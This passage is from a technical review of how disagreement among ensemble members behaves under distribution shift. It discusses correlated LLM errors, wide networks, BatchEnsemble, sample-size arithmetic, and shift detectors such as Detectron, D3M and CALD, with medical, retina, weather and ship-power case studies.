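Models from different companies share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% for random choices. In that collection, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing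 a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after the researchers accounted for these factors.

Models may agree on wrong answers for reasons other than similar training. A wrong option may seem plausible to any reader, or the answer key may be wrong. The most accurate models make few other errors, which could partly explain why this agreement rises with accuracy.

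The cause of shared mistakes matters little to someone who uses agreement in place of labels. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, grading other models against its answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen models with independent errors, each 70% accurate, would produce a correct majority on about 95% of questions, so shared errors seem to have hurt the vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the models did disagree, often usefully, but voting gave no way to tell which of them to trust.

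*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o (a 2024 model), Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and concludes that three models are barely more informative than one. The correlation may exaggerate the similarity. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), all forecasters' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips, and two forecasters make independent guesses around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with people is more informative, but only if the human figures come from similar questions.

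These three studies show that quite different models can agree on wrong answers. They do not compare the same models before and after a shift, so they do not show whether a shift makes such agreement more common.

### Wider networks and a lower level of disagreement

Members can also become more alike because each one is larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where this must happen. Divide an ensemble into groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat the groups as the new members. Mutual information then splits into two parts:

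mutual information among all members = mutual information between groups + average mutual information within groups

As the groups grow, their averages converge, and the between-group part of the disagreement goes to zero. The members still disagree, but all of their disagreement is now within the groups, so the group averages don't show it.

Kirsch took 24 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Mutual information on SVHN, the house-number photographs, collapsed as the groups grew. The AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 declined too, though only modestly. Simple arithmetic predicts the collapse. If single members have variance σ², then S groups of M members have an expected variance of

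(S − 1)/S · σ²/M

This falls 23-fold, from 0.958σ² for 24 groups of one to 0.042σ² for two groups of twelve. The estimate of spread is also much noisier with two groups than with 24, which may explain some or all of the decline in AUROC.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network is itself a kind of ensemble, and that averaging over its many internal parts hides their disagreement. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied their width. As the networks got wider, mutual information fell both on the digits and on unfamiliar images such as clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. But the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly.

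Mutual information can fall while AUROC stays high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, wider networks could have lower mutual information on every image, with a larger drop on familiar ones.

| Networks | Three familiar images | Three unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Wide | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0025 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.00 |

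The gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.130 to 0.017, but the wide networks still separate the images perfectly. Kirsch's results fit this pattern, since the fall was most pronounced on the familiar digits. However, an operator who switches to a larger model has to set the alarm threshold again, because a cut-off of 0.05 would catch two of the three unfamiliar images with the narrow networks and none with the wide ones.

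The ranking does not always hold. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection got significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by cutting a single wide network into ten overlapping sub-networks. Their mutual information came close to that of a full ensemble of the same width. But the procedure selected sub-networks that fitted the training data and differed as much as possible, so the selection may have created the disagreement rather than revealed what the network had been averaging away.

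In support of the hypothesis, Kirsch states that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their random starts, so that disagreement vanishes completely. He calls the connection speculative, and the claim is too strong as it stands. For very wide networks trained on squared error until they fit the data, the standard theory gives

prediction at x = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) yᵢ + [ f₀(x) − Σᵢ cᵢ(x) f₀(xᵢ) ]

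Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training, and the coefficients cᵢ(x) are the same for all members. As in the linear model, the sum is the same for all members but the bracket differs between them, because f₀ remains random even at infinite width under the usual initialisation. The bracket is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere.

Suppose there is one training input, and the starting functions have variance 1 everywhere and correlation r between their values at that input and at x. If we take c(x) = r for simplicity, the variance across members at x is 1 − r². This is 0.19 when x is similar to the training input (r = 0.9) and 0.96 when it is dissimilar (r = 0.2), so infinitely wide members can still disagree more away from the data.

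The members become identical only if their starting functions are zero or very small, as they effectively are in Dern and colleagues' random-feature models, where variance does vanish with width. In networks of finite width, the coefficients also differ between members, but the disagreement this causes shrinks as the networks get wider. The theory is compatible with the decline on MNIST, but it gives no reason to expect disagreement to disappear.

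### Seeds, folds and shared weights

How an ensemble is built also affects how alike its members are. Many medical projects reuse the networks from five-fold cross-validation instead of training a deep ensemble. Cross-validation of this kind splits the data into five parts and trains each network on a different four of them. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies that used ensembles to outline structures in medical images. Of the ten described as using deep ensembles, seven had used networks from cross-validation.

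Members trained on different cross-validation folds disagree partly because each has missed a different fifth of the data. This could be an advantage if members trained alike are wrong alike, but it complicates testing, since every scan in the dataset was training data for four of the five members. To avoid this, Shet and colleagues used three seeds on one fixed split, so the held-out brain scans were new to every member.

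Kirscher and colleagues compared ensembles trained on five folds with ensembles trained from five seeds, using MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Both kinds of ensemble outlined the structures about equally well. The seed ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. On the MRI scans, their average calibration error was 16.7%, against 19.3% for the fold ensembles. On two of the datasets, the fold ensembles' uncertainty matched the differences between human experts more closely.

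Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that seeds are better at detecting failures, but the evidence for this is weak. The average error among accepted cases was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower with seeds, and no difference was statistically significant. Under shift, seeds were 2.6 points better on MRI scans from another site (only four patients), 0.2 better on CT scans with cysts that distort the organs, and 4.3 worse on retina photographs from another eye centre. The first and last differences could easily be due to chance. These figures measure only how useful disagreement was, so they do not show whether it rises more with folds under shift.

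BatchEnsemble saves memory by making members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix, and each member rescales the matrix's rows and columns with its own two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, a member of a deep ensemble has 250,000 weights of its own, while a BatchEnsemble member has 1,000.

Zamyatin and colleagues measured what this costs in disagreement. The table sets BatchEnsemble's mutual information beside the deep-ensemble figures given earlier.

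| Method | CIFAR-10 | Strongest corruption | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost never predicted different digits, even on shifted images. Zamyatin and colleagues conclude that BatchEnsemble behaves like a single model. That is fair in absolute terms, but on the CIFAR-10 networks BatchEnsemble's mutual information rose about fourfold under corruption, not far from the deep ensemble's 4.8-fold rise. Rounding makes the fourfold figure imprecise.

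In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using tabular and time series data. To create a shift, they moved records with extreme values in two influential columns from the training data to the test set. They measured disagreement as the variance of ten members' predicted values.

| Dataset | Method | Before shift | After shift |
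|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 |
| California house prices | BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Diabetes progression | Deep ensemble | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Diabetes progression | BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the house prices, disagreement rose greatly in both ensembles, and about five times as much in the deep ensemble as in BatchEnsemble. Both had a typical error of about 0.18 after the shift, or 0.03 when squared. The deep ensemble's total predicted variance was 0.417, about 13 times too large, and BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, between three and four times too large. On the diabetes data, the shift barely affected the errors, and disagreement stayed flat.

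Blørstad and colleagues suspect that weight sharing works worse in convolutional image networks, which already reuse weights across an image. They acknowledge that this cannot explain the MNIST result, since those networks were not convolutional. The ordering of the two methods also varied on tabular data. On a dataset of spoken vowels, BatchEnsemble's disagreement rose more under shift than the deep ensemble's, even though its members shared most of their weights.

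## Do small shifts leave disagreement flat, or is the rise too small to detect?

Small shifts are the first case where the four views lead to different predictions. CIFAR-10.1 images look almost the same as CIFAR-10 images, but networks make more mistakes on them. Disagreement should therefore barely rise if it depends on how far inputs have moved from the training data, but rise clearly if it follows the error rate. If members trained the same way make the same mistakes, disagreement could stay flat while accuracy falls. The view that disagreement repeats single-model uncertainty is compatible with all of these results, because it concerns inputs on which the members are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues found almost no change in disagreement on such inputs.

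### How large a rise the agreement lines imply

We can estimate the rise from the lines Baek and colleagues fitted to pairs of networks. Suppose two networks disagree on 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

1. They agree on 95%, which has a probit of 1.645.
2. The CIFAR-10.1 line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, so the probit on the new images is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205.
3. A probit of 1.205 corresponds to 88.6% agreement, or 11.4% disagreement.

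The table repeats this calculation for other shifts, using assumed starting rates. The error column gives the error rate that the corresponding accuracy line predicts for a network whose original error rate equals the starting rate.

| Shift | Rate before | Disagreement after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5% | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5% | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 20% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
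| FMoW (satellite images) | 30% | 35.2% | 36.8% |

Disagreement more than doubles on CIFAR-10.1. This fits the view that disagreement follows the error rate better than it fits a simple version of the distance argument, at least if distance means how different the images look to people. FMoW is a natural shift and not a small one, but it has the smallest rise in the table, so the type of shift is a poor predictor of how much disagreement will change.

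Two members of one deep ensemble may disagree somewhat more or less than these lines predict, since most of the pairs are models with different designs. But copies of a model saved during a single training run followed nearly the same lines, so sharing a design does not by itself seem to prevent disagreement from rising.

### How many inputs it takes to see the rise

Suppose an operator compares equally large samples of original and new data. The test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). If the disagreement rates are p₁ before the shift and p₂ after it, each sample needs about

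n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

inputs, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A rise from 5% to 11.4% requires about 285 inputs per sample. The ImageNetV2 rise requires about 330 and the FMoW rise about 1,270.

Detecting a rise in disagreement from 5% to 6% requires about 8,150 inputs, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. An operator with a few hundred inputs would probably not detect the rise. But if the agreement line holds, the error rate will also have risen by only about one percentage point, so the rises that are hardest to detect tend to come from the least harmful shifts.

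A shift that does little harm less reliably produces only a small rise in disagreement when the measure uses the full probabilities. When Shet and colleagues degraded brain scans, disagreement among their three networks rose clearly, although the outlines got only slightly worse. The average confidence of the three networks responded less than their disagreement, but more than the confidence of one network.

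Most operators have far more original data than new data. If they know the original disagreement rate almost exactly, about 118 new inputs are enough to detect the rise from 5% to 11.4%. Adding members to the ensemble can also reduce the number of inputs needed. In a two-class task with five members, at most six of the ten pairs can disagree on any one input, so averaging over the pairs makes the score less noisy. Two samples of at most 159 inputs each would then be enough.

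All these numbers assume independent inputs. Repeated scans of a patient or neighbouring video frames tend to produce the same disagreement again and again. If each group contains m inputs whose disagreements have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) r

With 20 frames per video clip and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 10.5, so the 285 inputs become about 3,000 frames from 150 clips. An operator who treats the frames as independent underestimates the random variation by a factor of about 3.2, so a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would give false alarms more than half the time.

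A daily check at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year, even with independent inputs. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about one every three years, but raises the number of inputs needed from 285 to about 620.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Hospitals may not want to wait for hundreds of patients before finding out that a model no longer works. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) compared ordinary ensemble disagreement with their own test, Detectron, on batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Detectron trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one.

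1. Start with a copy of the deployed classifier and a batch of unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train the copy to keep giving the right answers on the labelled training data, but to change its answers on the new batch. Stop if its accuracy on separate original data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the inputs on which it now disagrees with the deployed classifier, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
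4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of original data, and raise an alarm if the share for the new batch exceeds 95% of those results.

The idea is that copies can easily change their answers on unfamiliar inputs without performing worse on the original data, but this is harder on familiar inputs. The comparison with original batches is essential because a flexible network trained for long enough can learn to disagree on almost any input.

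For K classes, the loss that encourages disagreement at an input x is

disagreement loss = −1/(K − 1) · Σ ln g(k), summed over every class k except the deployed classifier's answer

where g(k) is the copy's probability for class k. Suppose there are three classes and the deployed classifier answers A. A copy that gives A a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each has a loss of 3.00. If it gives A 0.10 and the others 0.45 each, the loss is 0.80. Each new input has a weight of 1 divided by the batch size plus one. With 50 inputs, the total weight is 50/51, so changing all 50 answers counts for less than getting one more training example right.

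Ginsberg and colleagues used three shifts. The deployed network's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. The third shift used heart-disease records from different countries. A small neural network's chance of ranking a patient with the disease above one without it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

For the ordinary ensembles, the test measured the share of inputs on which the members were not unanimous and compared it to the share in a reference set of original data. The table gives the power of each test at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tests marked "Entropy" used predictive entropy instead of the predicted labels.

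| Shift | Inputs | Ordinary, disagreement | Ordinary, entropy | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 40% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 11% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
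| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0% | 32% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10.1, ordinary disagreement had 74% power with 50 images, more than the earlier arithmetic might suggest. These networks made more errors to begin with. If two of them disagree about as often as they err, the agreement line implies that disagreement would rise from 13% to about 22%, which a test on 50 images would detect about half the time. Counting every image on which any of five members disagree gives higher rates and a larger rise. If that share rose from 25% to 40%, for example, the power would be about two thirds.

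On Camelyon17, small batches do not seem to be the main problem. If the share of slides without a unanimous answer had risen in line with the error rate, from 7% to 19%, a batch of 50 would have detected the rise about three times in four. The measured power was only 13%, barely higher than with batches of 10, so disagreement must have changed much less than accuracy. The entropy test had 82% power on the same batches, so the ensemble's probabilities had changed even though its members still mostly chose the same labels. That test detects any change in entropy, including a fall, so its result does not show that the members became less confident.

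On the heart-disease records, by contrast, power was close to zero with 10 and 20 patients but reached 32% with 50, as one would expect if disagreement had risen but small batches were not enough to detect it. The reference set also contained only 120 patients, compared with 1,000 images for the other two shifts.

Detectron leads on the heart data partly because it used boosted decision trees there, while the ordinary ensemble used neural networks. On both image datasets, all the tests used the same network design, so the comparison is fairer. But Ginsberg and colleagues trained the ordinary members with one fixed set of seeds, and members trained with other seeds might have disagreed more on Camelyon17.

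The Camelyon17 result suggests that networks that give different answers existed, but ordinary training did not find them. In the earlier example of sheep and goats, a copy trained to disagree could use the animal's shape instead of the ground.

### What newer tests add

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that Detectron's loss does not always produce as much disagreement as possible. The flaw is easy to see for an input that the deployed classifier gets right. Let s be how common such inputs are in the original data and t how common they are in the new data, with the loss's weighting included in t. A copy that aims for the largest difference in disagreement should change its answer whenever t is greater than s. But minimising the loss gives

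probability of the original answer = s / (s + t)

probability of each other class = t / [(K − 1)(s + t)]

The copy's top class therefore changes only if t is more than K − 1 times s. With two classes the conditions are the same, but with ten classes t must be more than nine times s. The loss divides its reward among all the wrong classes, so none of them easily overtakes the original answer. Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw, and it gave their shift detector more power. Of the three shifts in Ginsberg and colleagues' comparison, only CIFAR-10.1 has more than two classes, so the flaw cannot explain the results on the other two.

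Detectron also needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a monitor that needs neither. D3M trains one network whose last layer produces a range of possible outputs. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range and records the largest disagreement with the network's average prediction.

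With 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% of the time on Camelyon17. It allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 5% in Ginsberg and colleagues' tests. Ordinary disagreement also reached 74% on CIFAR-10.1 at the 5% rate, so D3M shows no advantage there, but it does on Camelyon17. The deep-ensemble figures in the D3M paper are identical to Ginsberg and colleagues' results for entropy, so they don't measure ordinary disagreement.

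A more sensitive test may also react to harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 14 shifts and a method called CALD. A PFN is a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables that takes a new task's training examples as part of its input. CALD briefly retrains the PFN's last layers to give different predictions from their original ones on a new batch, while still fitting some labelled original examples. If the new inputs resemble the original ones, these two goals conflict and the fit gets worse, so CALD raises an alarm when the fit is unusually good.

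With batches of 128 inputs, the better of two PFNs detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh, the heart-disease shift, 71% of the time. But CALD also raised an alarm almost every time on a bank-marketing dataset and a diabetes dataset, whose shifts the study classed as benign. These detection rates may be optimistic because the study used known shifted data to choose a training setting for each case, although a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

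"Benign" meant that accuracy fell by at most 4.8 percentage points. The bank-marketing model lost 4.4 points, which some operators would surely want to know. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, so an alarm about lost accuracy was clearly false.

None of CALD's 15 competitors was an ensemble. One, which used a single model's highest class probability, detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift 96% of the time and the Camelyon17 shift 97%. An operator with more than a hundred inputs may therefore not need disagreement to notice these shifts. But this method also raised many false alarms on the benign shifts, and raised one every time on the bank-marketing data.

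Training for disagreement works only if the models can change enough. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) used ensembles of 100 small neural networks or 100 decision trees that grow as data arrive. On one artificial stream with sudden changes, the neural networks revealed a change after 490 inputs on average, with no false alarms. The trees took 2,000 inputs and gave 18 false alarms. One detector that used true labels needed 61 inputs and gave two false alarms.

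Neves and colleagues attribute the trees' poor results to rigidity, because the trees learn mainly by adding branches and rarely revise old ones. Other kinds of tree may not have this problem. Ginsberg and colleagues retrained their boosted trees for each batch, and these worked well on the heart data.

### Three reasons for a flat reading

When disagreement appears flat, the shift may have done no harm, the test may have used too few inputs to detect a real rise, or the members may be making the same new mistakes.

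A harmless shift should ideally leave disagreement flat. Solozobov notes that models tend to keep agreeing when a change does not affect the boundary between their answers. The D3M study provides a likely example from hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no performance in later half-year periods, and D3M mostly raised no alarm. When the same kind of model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on older ones, its performance dropped clearly and D3M raised the alarm.

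An operator can check for a hidden rise by calculating a confidence interval for the change in disagreement. Suppose the members disagree on 10 of 200 original inputs and 14 of 200 new ones. The rise is two percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 6.7 points. This includes both zero and the 6.4-point rise implied by the CIFAR-10.1 line, so the result can't show whether disagreement rose or stayed flat. With 8,000 inputs in each sample and rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, the interval would be −0.5 to 0.9 points, which makes a large hidden rise very unlikely.

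A narrow interval around zero for the change in disagreement could mean either that the shift is harmless or that the models are making the same mistakes. Solozobov warns that disagreement misses any drift that affects all models in the same way. Detecting such drift requires labels, but not necessarily many. If the original error rate of 5% is well known, about 100 labelled new inputs are enough to detect a rise to 12% with 80% power. Detecting the corresponding rise in disagreement takes a similar number of inputs, 118, but they don't need labels.

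| Reason for the flat reading | Interval for the change in disagreement | Error on labelled new inputs | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless shift | Narrow, around zero | About the same | About the same |
| Hidden rise | Wide | Often higher | May or may not rise |
| Shared mistakes | Narrow, around zero | Higher | Higher |

The labels also show how many mistakes the members share. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* counts both identical mistakes and comparisons in which two members are wrong but give different answers. Its worked example has 12 identical mistakes and 7 different ones, so the members agree in 63% of the cases where both are wrong. An increase in identical mistakes after a shift is direct evidence that the members are failing together.

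When disagreement stays flat, the rise in average error is sometimes enough to show that members make identical mistakes more often. For example, if disagreement stays at 5% while average error rises from 5% to 12%, identical mistakes must have increased by at least 4.5 percentage points. With only two classes, the increase must be the full 7 points, because two wrong members always give the same answer.

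Poor calibration is weaker evidence of shared mistakes. Yu and colleagues found much worse calibration on RxRx1, a set of cell images, than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic versions of ImageNet objects. Yet ranking models by agreement matched their ranking by accuracy slightly more closely on RxRx1, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R.

An alarm from Detectron or a similar test can justify paying for labels when ordinary disagreement is flat, but CALD's false alarms show that an alarm does not prove harm. The operator should label a random sample of the whole new batch. Labelling only the inputs on which the members disagree would save effort, but it would miss every mistake they all share.

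## Does the rise appear when the hospital, the place or the date changes?

Blurring an image changes one thing by a known amount, but a new hospital may bring different scanners, sicker patients and different diagnostic practices all at once. The results on corrupted images may therefore not apply to natural shifts. Among the natural shifts described so far, disagreement clearly rose when the thyroid ensemble received images from another collection, but hardly changed when the facial-expression ensemble did.

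Most studies of natural shifts report accuracy and total uncertainty, but not how much the members disagree. Several studies report the errors of both single networks and ensembles, and the difference between the two gives an estimate of disagreement.

### From one hospital to another

Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, 2026) built a system that forecasts how a patient's disease will develop over five years. They trained it on ADNI, a long-running study with sites across the United States and Canada, and applied it without adjustment to 300 patients from OASIS-3, a collection from one research centre at Washington University. Balanced accuracy for the next diagnosis (the accuracy for each diagnosis, averaged) fell from 88.3% to 74.9%.

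The reported epistemic uncertainty, the part due to the model, was higher on OASIS-3 for all three forecast quantities. It was 1.21 times as high for a test of orientation, 1.34 times for a dementia severity score and 1.47 times for the volume of the hippocampus. The noise that the members predicted changed by at most 9%.

The five members are not a deep ensemble in the strict sense, because each trained on a random resample of the patients. Hariharan and colleagues chose resampling because it made the members' internal representations differ more than new seeds alone did. Each member then draws 40 possible futures for a patient, and

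epistemic term = variance of all 200 sampled forecasts − average variance the members predict

The epistemic term can be positive even when the members agree. The forecasts proceed in steps of six months, and each sampled value feeds into the next step, but the predicted variance covers only the newest step. Suppose all members are identical and predict that a score will stay where it is, plus noise with a variance of 1. After three steps the sampled forecasts have a variance of about 3, the predicted variance is still 1, and the remaining 2 counts as epistemic. No noise has carried over at the first step, and Hariharan and colleagues report an increase across all steps, so carried-over noise is probably not the whole explanation.

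The mix of patients is another possible cause, since dementia is more common in OASIS-3. Within ADNI, the epistemic standard deviation for the severity score was 0.12 for people with normal cognition, 0.60 for those with mild impairment and 0.96 for those with dementia. A larger share of dementia patients would raise the average even if the members' disagreement did not increase within any of these groups.

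The mix of patients seems to explain only part of the reported 34% rise in the epistemic term on OASIS-3. The members' predicted noise gives a rough estimate of the mix's effect, because it also depends on the diagnosis. For the severity score, the predicted noise was 6% higher on OASIS-3. If that increase came only from more dementia patients, their share would have gone from 14% to about 23%, which would raise the epistemic term by about 12%.

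OASIS-3 also lacks six of the cognitive measures, which the researchers replaced with ADNI averages. They argue that these constant values make the reported rise an underestimate. But the values could also inflate the rise, because the training data included almost no patients with both dementia and average test scores, and the members might disagree more on such patients.

Whatever its cause, the epistemic uncertainty was useful for finding errors. The 30% of OASIS-3 records with the highest epistemic uncertainty contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses. But epistemic uncertainty rose by less than 50%, while the balanced error rate more than doubled, from 11.7% to 25.1%.

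### Eye screening in another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested ensembles of three networks that decide whether a photograph of the retina shows eye disease serious enough for referral. In one test, the networks trained on American photographs and then classified Indian ones, taken with different equipment. In another, they trained on cases no worse than moderate and then classified severe ones.

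Predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty, separated Indian from American photographs with an AUROC of 0.417. This is below chance, so the ensemble was usually more certain about the unfamiliar Indian photographs, and an operator monitoring entropy would have had no warning of the shift. For severe cases the AUROC was 0.568, so the warning would have been weak.

Total uncertainty can fall while disagreement rises, however, and the published log losses suggest that this happened. The log loss of a prediction is −ln p(y), where y is the correct class. Subtracting the ensemble's loss from the members' average loss leaves

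(1/M) Σₘ ln( p̄(y) / pₘ(y) )

This is zero when all members give the correct class the same probability, and 0.51 when two members give it 0.9 and 0.1.

| Test photographs | Single network's log loss | Ensemble's log loss | Difference | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.27 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 90.3% |
| India | 2.68 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 87.5% |
| Moderate disease at most | 1.27 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 89.3% |
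| Severe disease | 2.27 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 74.5% |

The members' disagreement about the correct class was about 1.6 times as high on the Indian photographs and 1.9 times as high on the severe cases. The Indian losses varied a lot between training runs, so the first rise is less certain. Log loss also heavily weights cases where one member is confidently wrong, and a few such cases may account for much of the difference.

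The members also made more mistakes together on the Indian set. Band and colleagues examined the 30% of photographs with the lowest predictive entropy. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, cannot exceed predictive entropy, so the members largely agreed on these photographs. The ensemble was wrong on 2.1% of them in the American set and 9.9% in the Indian set. Average disagreement can therefore rise while confident, shared mistakes become more common.

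### What other medical studies measured

In digital pathology, the evidence is mostly about finding errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models on one CAMELYON collection of tissue slides and tested them on the other. Ensemble predictive entropy still separated correct from incorrect predictions, and did so more reliably than a single model's uncertainty. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, so this result doesn't show whether the members disagreed more on the new slides. That would be worth knowing because ordinary disagreement gave little warning on Camelyon17 in the small-batch tests.

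In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured disagreement among five networks on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The networks trained on scans from three French cities and one Dutch city. Their overlap score against expert outlines was 68.9% on new scans from those places and 57.5% on scans from Lausanne. The researchers used disagreement to rank the voxels in each scan for review, and reported how much error remains as experts correct the most uncertain voxels first. The remaining error depends on the quality of the networks' outlines and on the ranking, so it can get worse whether disagreement rises or falls.

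Other projects have not yet run this test. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), for example, used chest X-rays from a single institution and left evaluation on other hospitals' images to future work. Comparisons are also harder because many medical ensembles come from cross-validation. Kirscher and colleagues point out that this is the default in nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining structures in scans.

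### Other climates and rougher seas

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, assembled data from commercial weather, translation and self-driving services. The weather task is to predict temperature and type of precipitation from 123 measurements and forecasts. The training records came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test records came from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. One ensemble consisted of ten boosted-tree models with different seeds, and another consisted of neural networks called FT-Transformers.

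The later *Shifts 2.0* added four years of records from a cargo ship. The task is to predict engine power from speed, weather and similar data. It divided the records by wind speed and also by date, since growth on the hull and ageing sensors gradually change the readings.

For temperature and engine power, squared errors give the variance across members, as Brier scores did for photographs. On familiar ship records, the typical error was 1,296 kilowatts for a single network and 1,264 for an ensemble of ten. The squares of these errors differ by about 82,000, so the standard deviation among the members was 286 kilowatts. On the shifted records, the errors were 1,985 and 1,928, which gives a standard deviation of 472 kilowatts and a variance 2.7 times as high.

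The next table sets these estimates beside the medical ones. Rounding in the published errors makes the temperature ratios approximate.

| Shift | Members | Measure of disagreement | Ratio, shifted to original | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, ADNI to OASIS-3 | 5, resampled data | Epistemic term | 1.21 to 1.47 | Balanced accuracy 88.3% to 74.9% |
| Retina, United States to India | 3 networks | Log-loss difference | 1.6 | Accuracy 90.3% to 87.5% |
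| Retina, moderate to severe | 3 networks | Log-loss difference | 1.9 | Accuracy 89.3% to 74.5% |
| Temperature, new climates and dates | 10 tree models | Variance | 4.6 | Squared error 2.4 times as high |
| Temperature, new climates and dates | FT-Transformers | Variance | 2.2 | Squared error 2.2 times as high |
| Ship power, new winds and dates | 10 networks | Variance | 2.7 | Squared error 2.3 times as high |

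Disagreement rose in every row. For the neural networks that predict temperature and ship power, it grew roughly as much as the squared error, as expected if disagreement follows the error rate. The tree models' disagreement grew almost twice as much as their squared error. But Malinin and colleagues deliberately chose shifts on which models would perform poorly, so the weather rows are weak evidence about milder shifts.

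A variant of the ship data isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replaced the measured power with the output of a physics formula, so the correct answer depended on the inputs in the same way everywhere. They then drew test inputs evenly from the whole range of conditions, including combinations that crews avoid, such as high speed in severe weather. The implied variance was about ten times as high as on familiar inputs, while the ensemble's squared error was only 1.8 times as high. The under-constraint argument predicts a large rise in variance on such inputs, but nobody could have estimated the size of the error from that rise.

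### Disagreement against total uncertainty

Malinin and colleagues measured disagreement directly for precipitation type, which has nine classes, and tested how well that disagreement separates shifted records from familiar ones.

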